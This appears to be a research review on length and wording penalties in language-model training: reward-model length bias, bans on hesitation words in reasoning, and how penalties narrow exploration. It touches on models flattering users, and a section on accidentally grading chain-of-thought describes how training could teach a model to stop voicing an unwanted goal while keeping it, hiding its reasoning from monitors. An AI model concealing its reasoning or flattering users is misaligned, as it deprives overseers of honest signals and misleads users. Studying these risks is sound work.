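The alternative is to generate answers from both trained policies and measure quality and the other features directly. The scheme defines each cell of the table by the differences between the two policies on these measures, so the paper's second theorem, that this evidence is sufficient, has a short proof. The theorem also assumes the hardest parts, which are a measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious features. Any feature missing from the list can change without being noticed.

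Best-of-N selection can replace training in these tests and takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues used it with 64 answers per prompt to test two published corrections for length bias on five reward models.

One correction for length bias fits a curve of reward against answer length across all prompts together, then subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, this lowered the average strength of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five reward models tended to give longer answers to the same prompt lower scores.

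The two measures can differ. Suppose requests for essays get long answers that score about 8, and requests for a single fact get short answers that score about 4. On the curve, the four-point difference appears as an effect of length. Subtracting that effect then lowers the score of the longer of two essays, even if the reward model scored them equally.

The effects on quality were small. Answers chosen after this correction had length-adjusted win rates of 48.2 to 51.2 per cent against those chosen before it. On mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. The other correction removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero in all five cases on AlpacaEval. Four of the five won 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of their comparisons,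 and the fifth won 46.2 per cent.

Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped develop the more successful correction. The original paper on the other correction reported clear gains after full training, so the new results show only that it can fail in some settings.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, they found evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, though for two the evidence came only from their own comparison. Twelve reported higher quality in the policy's answers but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 gave too little evidence to classify. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy was.

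Missing evidence is thus much more common in this literature than demonstrated failure, and some of the twelve may well be successes. One of the clearer failures came from balancing a reward model's training data for length. A policy trained on that reward model wrote answers that averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before the training, and a judge model rated it worse in 45 per cent of comparisons and better in 25 per cent.

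### Length and agreement with the user

Penalising length might also change a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed existing answers to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept the posts where other Reddit users had blamed the writer, which gave 14,375 answers from eight models. A judge model had already labelled whether each answer endorsed what the writer did.

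Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95 per cent confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. Disagreeing with the user may take more words, either to explain why or to soften the criticism. If the same relationship holds among one policy's answers to a single prompt, the covariance formula predicts that a length penalty will make endorsement more common.

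There are reasons to doubt that prediction. When the eight models gave a separate verdict of guilty or not guilty, the verdicts were not reliably associated with the length of the written answer. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72.1 per cent of answers, so the result depends on what counts as sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also cite another study that found the opposite relationship in training, where optimising a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other.

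The penalised training runs were inconclusive. After each model answered a factual question, the researchers asked whether it was sure. The model abandoned 58 per cent of its right answers without the penalty, 65 per cent at λ = 4 and 60 per cent at λ = 8, with no significant change. It abandoned 65 per cent before training, which left limited room for an increase. This test also differs from the Reddit one, since a model can give up a correct fact under pressure without endorsing anybody's behaviour.

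### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to subtracting a length penalty from the reward. With this additive penalty, a policy can earn a higher reward by writing less, whether or not the answer is good. When correctness can be checked, developers can avoid this by penalising length only in correct answers. Chat answers don't divide neatly into correct and incorrect, because their quality varies by degrees.

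Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

R′ = R × 1/(1 + α ℓ/ℓ̄)

R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers in the same GRPO group. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is one third, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward, an answer half that long keeps about 86 per cent, and an answer one and a half times that long keeps 67 per cent.

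The table compares GR3 with a penalty that subtracts 0.1 per 100 tokens, using a group of two poor answers and two good ones. The four answers average 200 tokens.

| Answer | Original reward | After subtraction | After GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, 100 tokens | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Poor, 300 tokens | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Good, 100 tokens | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Good, 300 tokens | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

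Subtracting a length penalty favours the shorter answer in both pairs. Among the poor answers, this reverses the original order and reinforces an almost worthless answer because it is short. GR3 multiplies the reward instead, which barely changes a reward close to zero, so the longer poor answer stays ahead. Among the good answers, it favours the shorter one nearly as strongly as subtraction does, so GR3's pressure towards brevity grows as the answers improve.

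GR3 still trades quality for brevity. In this group, an answer of 100 tokens beats one of 300 tokens whenever its original reward is more than 78 per cent of the longer answer's. With an additive penalty, the shorter answer would instead have to come within a set number of points of the longer answer's original reward.

Multiplication also requires rewards that are never negative. If two answers both had a reward of −2, GR3 would change the shorter one's to −1.71 and the longer one's to −1.33, so the longer answer would get the higher reward. The repetition penalty has the same problem when it divides negative logits. Li and colleagues avoid negative rewards in chat training by subtracting a reference answer's score from the reward model's score, then converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5.

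Dividing an answer's length by the group's average adapts the penalty to each prompt. A request for an essay gets long answers, and GR3 penalises each essay only for its length relative to the others in the group. A fixed limit would treat every essay as too long. But GR3 sets no target length, so if every answer in a group doubled in length, their rewards would stay the same.

To choose α, Li and colleagues run a short trial and check whether an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would still have an advantage of at least zero. They pick the largest α that meets this condition in nearly every group, typically at least 99.9 per cent of groups. This keeps the penalty from routinely discouraging good answers of ordinary length, though an unusually long good answer can still get a negative advantage.

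The chat results compare GR3 with the model before training and with plain GRPO.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean length (tokens) | AlpacaEval score | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
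| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Qwen3-8B, GR3 kept answers at almost exactly their original length, and the Arena-Hard-Auto score still rose by 15.6 points. Nearly all of the growth in length under plain GRPO was therefore unnecessary for the gain on that benchmark. During GR3 training, answers first grew, then shortened once the reward had stabilised, as one would expect if the pressure to be brief increases with quality.

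The table contains no additive penalty, so it does not show that multiplication caused the improvement. Li and colleagues compare the two in training curves. Additive penalties of several strengths all shortened responses quickly and lowered the task reward, while the multiplicative version kept improving. However, the additive penalty in the Llama experiment shortened answers by a sixth without lowering MMLU accuracy, so additive penalties do not always lead to collapse.

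GR3 could also cause bias substitution. It uses the same Skywork reward model as the Llama experiment, and it still penalizes the tokens a hedge adds, especially in a good answer. The chat results cover scores and lengths but not confidence or sycophancy. Li and colleagues also report shorter solutions with equal or better accuracy in mathematics, where length limits apply mainly to written reasoning.

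### Reward models that separate length from content

Developers can stop the reward model from favouring long answers, rather than penalise the policy for writing them. ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that does not, and trains the policy on only the second. Lamparth and colleagues report that the method brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero with little loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. At equal answer lengths, ODIN's policies scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

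Two later attempts to reproduce ODIN got less favourable results. In one, its policy won 28 per cent of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31 per cent, but it used 206 tokens per answer instead of 261, which a reader who values brevity might consider a good result. In the other, ODIN scored lower than the model had before training, so the implementation may have been faulty.

FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then trains the reward model to remove that relationship. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises with length at first but levels off after about 100 tokens, so a curve fits better than a straight line. In all seven settings they reported, the trained or selected answers were shorter and won more comparisons after adjustment for length. Lamparth and colleagues classify both ODIN and FiMi-RM among the twelve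 works that showed better quality without checking enough other features.

Removing everything that correlates with length also removes part of the reward for completeness. A variant of ODIN keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so a longer answer can still score higher when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation. The policy trained this way won 37 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained without length correction and lost 28 per cent, and its answers were 13 per cent shorter. The developers reported a single run, and a language model judged the comparisons.

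## Penalties on the length and wording of reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and every token in it becomes part of the input for the next one. When a penalty removes a sentence from the reasoning, the model has to write everything that follows without it, whereas the reader loses nothing when a penalty removes a padded sentence from an answer.

Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so three small steps may succeed where one large step fails, provided the model can read back the 340 and the 68. Without the line about 68, it has to work out that product and add it at the same time. If the model then writes "Wait, let me check that" and repeats the addition, deleting the check doesn't change the answer as long as the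 first sum was right.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much models can depend on writing out their reasoning. When a prompt made the open model Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 20.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and from 97.5 to 59.5 per cent on the easier AMC 2023.

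A length penalty applies equally to needed and redundant tokens. A penalty on "wait" is more selective, because the word usually introduces a check or a new approach. But the model can't tell whether a check is redundant until it has made it. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right at first, then checks every answer and repairs six of the ten errors. The 90 checks of right answers were redundant, but removing all checks would lower the score from 96 to 90. On 100 harder problems, the model might get 40 right at first and repair 30 errors by checking, so removing the checks would lower the score from 70 to 40. Checking can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers have tried to find out whether checking repairs more answers than it spoils, almost always on mathematics, science or code, where a program can mark the answer.

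### Banning hesitation words

Wang and colleagues propose NoWait, a method that bans a list of words while the model reasons. They built the list by running QwQ-32B on the AIME 2025 problems 32 times and collecting frequent words from the output. The 17 words they print include "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and "again". For each model, they gave a large negative logit to every token that contains a listed word. This rule also matches "know", which contains "now", and "many", which contains "any", so someone has to remove harmless tokens from the matches by hand. Wang and colleagues mention removing "Ohio", which contains "oh".

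The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

Each AIME has 30 problems, and the researchers ran each test five times, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. The differences on AIME are too small to count as gains or losses, but the reductions in length are much clearer.

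The models still checked their work under the ban. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times without the ban. With the ban, it still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations, but only once. This substitution was useful because the fault was the repetition, and the model found other words for the checks.

In another, less reassuring example from Wang and colleagues, a model watches a video of a pendulum experiment and has to say how the pendulum's energy changes. It wavers between the options for 2,119 tokens without the ban, but gives the same answer in 445 tokens with it. They call the shorter reasoning more straightforward, but the abridged version they print describes what the woman in the video does, praises the demonstration and picks an option, without any argument about energy.

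Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight expressions, including "wait", "hold on" and "however", in a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that responses on six mathematics benchmarks became 30.6 per cent shorter while the average score rose from 43.9 to 44.0. But the six scores they print average 41.5 before the ban and 40.9 after, so a small loss is more likely than a small gain.

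Their test also favoured the ban. It cut off every response at 8,192 tokens. Without the ban, the model averaged 7,410 tokens on AIME 2024, so many responses must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. Under such a limit, anything that shortens the reasoning helps the model finish. Ding and colleagues found that the ban lowered failures caused by excessive reflection or truncation from 86 to 37 per cent. If those are shares of all failures, other kinds of mistake must have become much more common, because the total number of failures hardly changed.

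### A milder penalty on quantised models

A ban removes a word even where the model gives it a very high probability. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted a fixed λ, between 0.5 and 4, from the logits of 50 hesitation markers. In the responses where Ding and colleagues' model used "wait" most, it gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred. At a temperature of 1, subtracting 2 from the word's logit would lower that probability to about 0.50, and subtracting 4 to about 0.12, if none of the alternatives were penalised.

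Lotfi and colleagues studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One severe 3-bit method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent and lengthened its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors, after checking that it agreed with human labels over 95 per cent of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the quantised model reached the right answer in its reasoning but did not give it as its final answer.

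| Errors on 500 problems | Overthinking | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 19 | 53 | 72 |
| 3-bit | 139 | 126 | 265 |
| 3-bit with penalty | 58 | 136 | 194 |

The penalty removed 81 overthinking errors and added ten of other kinds. Less reconsideration improved the answers in this case because the model had often replaced a right answer with a wrong one when it reconsidered.

The researchers repeated the test with other lists of 50 tokens. Penalising random tokens had almost no effect. Penalising the tokens on which the quantised and original models agreed most closely, mainly mathematical symbols and formatting, lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points and made the reasoning up to 41 per cent longer. Those tokens record the computation, and a model that can't write them easily probably has to reach its answer less directly. Strong penalties on a third list, the tokens on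 which the two models differed most, also lowered accuracy. This list overlapped with the hesitation markers but included words such as "so", which can bring reasoning to a close.

In full-precision models, which are closer to what most people use, the penalty shortened reasoning by 5.6 to 10 per cent, and accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Those figures use the best λ for each model. Choosing the best of several noisy results raises average accuracy even if the penalty has no effect on it, so the gains are probably smaller than they look. Some individual scores fell, including that of one quantised version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which went from 35.1 to 31.7 per cent on a coding benchmark.

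### When suppression hurts

NoWait did badly on some models. Wang and colleagues also tried it on three smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by distillation, which means training on reasoning written by a larger model. On AMC 2023, these models lost no more accuracy than Qwen3-32B did, but the loss exceeded 5 points on AIME 2024 and 12 points on AIME 2025. We would expect this pattern if checks repair more errors on hard problems. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that answers questions about images, lost 3.4 points on average as its reasoning shrank by about half. On the hardest of its four benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent, so it lost about a fifth of its right answers.

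Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, looked for an explanation in where "wait" occurs in a model's reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, asked for an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct one. This probability often stayed low for a long time and then jumped. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink, because the model typically goes on to revise or extend its approach, and one after the jump a recall, because the model typically rechecks an answer it already has.

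If the labels are accurate, a ban on "wait" removes useful rethinks as well as recalls that are mostly redundant. A penalty that started only after the jump would be better targeted, but finding the jump this way requires the correct answer, which nobody has while the model is working on a new problem. The method also can't separate useful hesitations from redundant ones in a model's plan for a wedding speech, which has no single correct answer.

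The value of a rethink also depended on the model. R1-32B had learned from about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other text, and s1.1-32B from about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote roughly one and a half times as many rethinks, but each was only about a quarter as likely to be followed by a large jump. Hwang and colleagues infer that s1.1-32B learned from its small dataset to write the word, but not when the word is useful.

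Much of the other evidence about "wait" is ambiguous. At the start of a paragraph, R1-32B gave the word an average probability of 25.8 per cent in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4 per cent in reasoning that ended in a right one. Ding and colleagues found twice as many hesitation words in wrong responses as in right ones. Neither result shows that the words cause errors, because hard problems lead to both more hesitation and more wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues say that their analysis of "wait" is correlational.

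In their one experiment on suppression, the researchers suppressed the words that were more probable in wrong reasoning for each model and averaged its accuracy over mathematics and science benchmarks. R1-32B's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent and QwQ-32B's from 74.7 to 70.1. The accuracy of s1.1-32B, which was less thoroughly trained, rose from 70.2 to 71.2. It gained more, reaching 74.9, when the researchers suppressed words associated with right answers, such as "therefore" and "so". This may be because the model had learned to use the words of good reasoning better than it had learned to reason.

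### Why the studies disagree

QwQ-32B appears in three of the four studies, with three different results.

| Study | Model | Words suppressed | Length | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 17, banned | −16% to −31% | −2.0 to +4.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distilled Qwen3 models | The same 17, banned | – | A loss of over 12 on AIME 2025 |
| Ding and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8, banned | −32% | −0.6 |
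| Lotfi and colleagues | QwQ-32B, full precision | 50, less likely | −10% | +1.7 |
| Hwang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | "Alternatively", "this", "if", "in", "the" | – | −4.6 |
| Hwang and colleagues | R1-32B | "Wait", "alternatively", "but", "in", "if" | – | −3.7 |

The word lists probably explain a large part of the disagreement. The list that Hwang and colleagues used for QwQ-32B includes "the", "in" and "if" but not "wait". A model that is discouraged from writing "if" will be worse at splitting a problem into cases, regardless of how often it hesitates. Their result is good evidence that suppressing words can damage reasoning, but weak evidence about hesitation.

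The test conditions differed too. Without any suppression, Wang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B solved 73.3 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, while Hwang and colleagues found 56.7 per cent. Limits on length also varied, from 8,192 tokens for Ding and colleagues to 32,768 for NoWait, and a tight limit makes any method that shortens reasoning look better.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses in the smaller Qwen3 models to distillation, arguing that these models depend on the structure of the reasoning they copied, which the ban breaks up. But four of the five models that Lotfi and colleagues tested were also distilled, as was the one that Ding and colleagues used, and none of them lost much. Lotfi and colleagues used a milder penalty, which could explain their result because it lets a model write "wait" where the word is very probable. Ding and colleagues used a full ban, but their shorter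 list left "check", "verify" and "again" available. Separating these causes would require testing the same list at several penalty strengths on both distilled and non-distilled models, with a generous limit on length.

For now, a mild penalty on real hesitation markers seems fairly safe on moderately difficult problems and saves roughly a tenth of the tokens in a full-precision model. A ban saves more tokens but can cause large losses on hard problems.

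### Training a model to reason briefly

Developers who want short reasoning by default can reward it in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) gives every response a length score that depends on the other responses to the same problem:

s = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Here ℓ is the length of the response, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. A correct response receives s. A wrong response receives s if s is negative and zero otherwise, so it gets no reward for being short. In a group of three correct responses with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Responses of 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 tokens get the same three scores, so a difference of 10 tokens can affect the score as much as a difference of 4,000. Moonshot AI found that the length score could slow learning early in training, so it began training without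 the score.

*O1-Pruner* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares each response with the starting model instead:

R = L_ref/L − 1 + w(A − A_ref)

L is the length of the response, and L_ref is the starting model's average length on that problem. A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A_ref is the starting model's average accuracy, and w sets the weight of accuracy. Suppose L_ref is 8,000 tokens and w is 2. Cutting the length from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens adds one point to the score, and cutting it to 2,000 adds two more. Being right adds only two points, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens scores one point higher than a right answer of 8,000.

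Wang and colleagues compared O1-Pruner with their own method on QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of the model.

| Method | AMC 2023 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.5% | 4,143 | 42.0% | 8,979 |
| O1-Pruner | 77.5% | 2,399 | 33.3% | 4,289 |
| NoWait | 86.0% | 3,396 | 42.0% | 5,764 |

O1-Pruner saved the most tokens, but it lost about 6 per cent of the right answers on the easier test and 21 per cent on the harder one, AIME, where the loss amounts to between two and three problems out of 30. These numbers come from the developers of a rival method. Still, the drop in accuracy is consistent with the earlier GRPO calculations, in which a length penalty can discourage long correct solutions.

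Better-designed training seems to reduce the loss of accuracy. *DRPO* computes the advantages of right and wrong answers separately to avoid discouraging long correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 77 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.1 per cent. A competing method shortened them by 68 per cent and lowered accuracy by 4.3 per cent. *DLER* attributes most of the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimisation. It uses a simple penalty, giving no reward to a response that exceeds the length limit, and changes how training normalises rewards and selects problems. It reports cutting length by more than 70 per cent, with higher accuracy than earlier methods for short reasoning.

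A developer can also let the user choose the length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put a target length in each prompt and reduced the reward in proportion to how far the reasoning's length was from the target. A user with a hard problem can then ask for longer reasoning, but they have to know that the problem is hard.

Training can target hesitation words as well as length. Ding and colleagues' method, DuP-PO, sampled eight responses to each problem, four of them with eight hesitation expressions banned. It doubled the advantage of correct responses written under the ban and the negative advantage of hesitation words in unsuccessful responses written without it. Hesitation words in a correct response got no credit if a response without them had also succeeded. Otherwise they kept their credit, so the method could still reinforce hesitation on problems that seemed to need it.

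DuP-PO shortened responses by about 15 per cent, half as much as the outright ban did. Its six reported scores average 44.7, against 41.5 for the untrained model and 43.7 for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the problems, and about one point came from the treatment of hesitation. On AIME 2025, however, DuP-PO scored 21.7, lower than ordinary GRPO's 23.2.

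### Rewarding a single language

Some developers restrict the wording of reasoning so that people can read it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the model often mixed languages in its chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward for language consistency, which is the fraction of words in the target language. If the target was English, reasoning with 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones would receive 0.95. DeepSeek added this to the reward for a correct answer.

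The company reported that the reward slightly lowered performance, and kept it because people prefer reasoning they can follow. Unlike a word ban, this reward measures something close to what the developer wants, since a reader who knows no Chinese can't follow a Chinese sentence. But a model working out how to translate a Chinese poem into English has good reason to quote the poem, and each quoted word lowers its score.

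Forcing one language during generation can hurt performance more. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, stopped a model that mixed Chinese and English from switching between them, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 5.6 points. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch would help. Using it to decide which switches to allow raised accuracy, so some switches were useful and others harmful. Part of the 5.6-point drop may come from the blocking itself, which can force unlikely continuations, as other masks do.

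### Accidental grading of reasoning

A developer can also put pressure on reasoning without meaning to. In much of training, a language model grades each response, and if the grader can see the reasoning, the reasoning may affect the score. This worries developers because they read reasoning to check for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, but notes researchers' fear that changes in training could easily weaken it. In 2025, researchers found that when training penalises certain wording in reasoning, the wording can vanish while the behaviour it revealed continues.

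In 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally shown graders the reasoning of several models in its GPT-5 series. The mistake affected three kinds of reward, according to *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, an article on the Mexican news site SDP Noticias. The first scored how useful a whole response was, and involved less than 0.6 per cent of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and less than 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. The second penalised unnecessary requests for confirmation, and affected GPT-5.3 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The third penalised models for following prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text the model reads. It involved less than 0.3 per cent of samples for GPT-5.3 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.2 onwards. The mistake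 did not affect GPT-5.5.

OpenAI found the errors with an automated system that searches the graders' input for reasoning text. OpenAI then corrected the rewards and looked for damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, describes the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear difference in the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders reward certain properties of reasoning, such as sounding confident, to see how much training it took to change them. The amounts of training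 tested were not enough to change these properties, even though all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agrees that serious damage is unlikely. In its review, it estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80 per cent of the concern that the news would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. It still has reservations about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. The comparison of graders has limited precision, because two graders that can't see the reasoning also disagree when their prompts differ slightly. If they disagree 3 per cent of the time, nobody would notice a further 1 per cent caused by the reasoning.

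In the review's hypothetical example, 0.1 per cent of the affected responses contain reasoning that mentions a goal the developers would not want, and the grader marks down only those responses. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the share of affected responses at 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whereas the news report gives 0.6 per cent for that model and 1.5 per cent for the mini model. Even at the higher figure, the responses that mention the goal would make up 15 in a million. (The review gives ten times that, apparently because of a multiplication error.) But if the whole training run covered ten trillion tokens, which is the review's guess, they would account for 150 million tokens. The review puts the chance that the accident made the models suppress signs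 of this sort at perhaps 3 per cent.

OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by testing how quickly training removes rare statements of this kind, as the review suggests. It could also publish how much training it uses, though it treats that information as commercially sensitive. According to the review, the published case would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had chosen its evidence selectively, though the reviewer does not assume this.

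Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4 was also exposed, seemingly because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid doing this.

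Reading 100 random examples of what the graders receive, as Redwood Research suggests, would almost certainly have revealed the larger error. If 8 per cent of them contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding a case of the smaller error, so a developer would need an automated search for that one.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it hides models' reasoning from automated graders. That removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but training can still affect it indirectly in two ways. Patterns that training rewards in answers can spread into the reasoning, and developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on whatever the older models had learned to leave out. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these indirect effects matter more than the small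 amount of accidental grading.

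## How penalties narrow what a model tries in training

A policy in training learns only from the responses it samples. If a penalty makes one way of writing rare early on, the policy may almost never produce it again, so training has little chance to reinforce it. Researchers call the variety of sampled responses exploration and have studied it mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can count the successes.

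### The chance of sampling a good response

Suppose a model is learning to write short stories, 10 per cent of its stories are good, and training compares a group of 16 stories for each prompt. The chance that a group contains at least one good story is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. The developer then stops rewarding stories over 1,000 words, and only a tenth of the good stories are within that limit. Now 1 per cent of stories are both good and short enough, so the chance that a group contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent.

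| Stories per group | At least one good story | At least one good story within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 32 | 97% | 28% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |

In two thirds of the groups of 16, every good story is too long. With a mild penalty, those stories could still score above the group's average, and GRPO would reinforce them. If they receive no reward at all, they count as failures, and training reinforces any mediocre short stories in the group. Long stories then become rarer. If the share of good long stories falls from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups will contain one, so removing the limit later would help very slowly. A KL term would counteract this decline, but *MiroMind-M1* (2025), which describes a model trained for mathematics, notes that developers often leave it out to encourage long reasoning.

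The calculation assumes that the 16 stories are independent and equally likely to be good. Separate samples from one policy for one prompt are independent, but the chance of success differs between prompts. If the model writes good stories 20 per cent of the time for half the prompts and never for the other half, the average is still 10 per cent, but only 49 per cent of groups contain a good story. Larger groups don't help with the prompts for which the model never writes one. The same split lowers the 15 per cent figure for good short stories only to 14 per cent. That figure could not rise above 16 per cent however the developer arranges the sampling, because a group of 16 contains 0.16 good short stories on average.

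*DLER* reports training a model on mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 4,000 tokens per response. At first, all 16 responses earned nothing on nearly half the problems, mainly because they were too long. Later, all 16 earned the full reward on almost 40 per cent of the problems, typically the easier ones. When all 16 responses earn the same reward, the model can't learn from them which are better. According to *DLER*, the model also learned from the easy problems to stop at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When the researchers discarded these groups of responses and sampled other problems instead, responses first got shorter and then grew to use more of the limit.

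*SIRI* (2025) states that such a limit works only if the group contains a correct response below the limit and another response, right or wrong, above it.

### Penalties for the wrong format

A format penalty can cause the same problem with answers of any length. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight responses per problem. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The standard reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, the researchers also trained with a reward of −1 for any response that did not put its final answer in a box.

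The format penalty harmed Llama-3.1-8B most. Its responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format at first, but later became less accurate and wrote much shorter reasoning. Zeng and colleagues show these results only as curves. In their main runs, which had no format penalty, Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 per cent and Qwen's from 40.3 to 55.2 per cent.

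A made-up example shows what may have happened to Llama. Suppose a base model gets 20 per cent of problems right and boxes 10 per cent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A group of eight answers contains a right one 83 per cent of the time, but a boxed right one only 15 per cent of the time. Boxed wrong answers appear in 49 per cent of groups, and they score 0, while unboxed right answers score −1. The model would therefore learn to box its answers before it learned much mathematics, and training would discourage most of its right answers along the way.

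This explanation fits Qwen less well. Qwen used boxes from the start, so few of its right answers can have lost reward, and its later decline probably had some other cause.

Zeng and colleagues measured exploration with pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Training Mistral-Small-24B without the format penalty raised its pass@k by 13 to 30 points for values of k up to 128. But they compared the runs with and without the penalty only on accuracy and length, so their conclusion that the penalty restricted exploration is an inference, though a plausible one for Llama.

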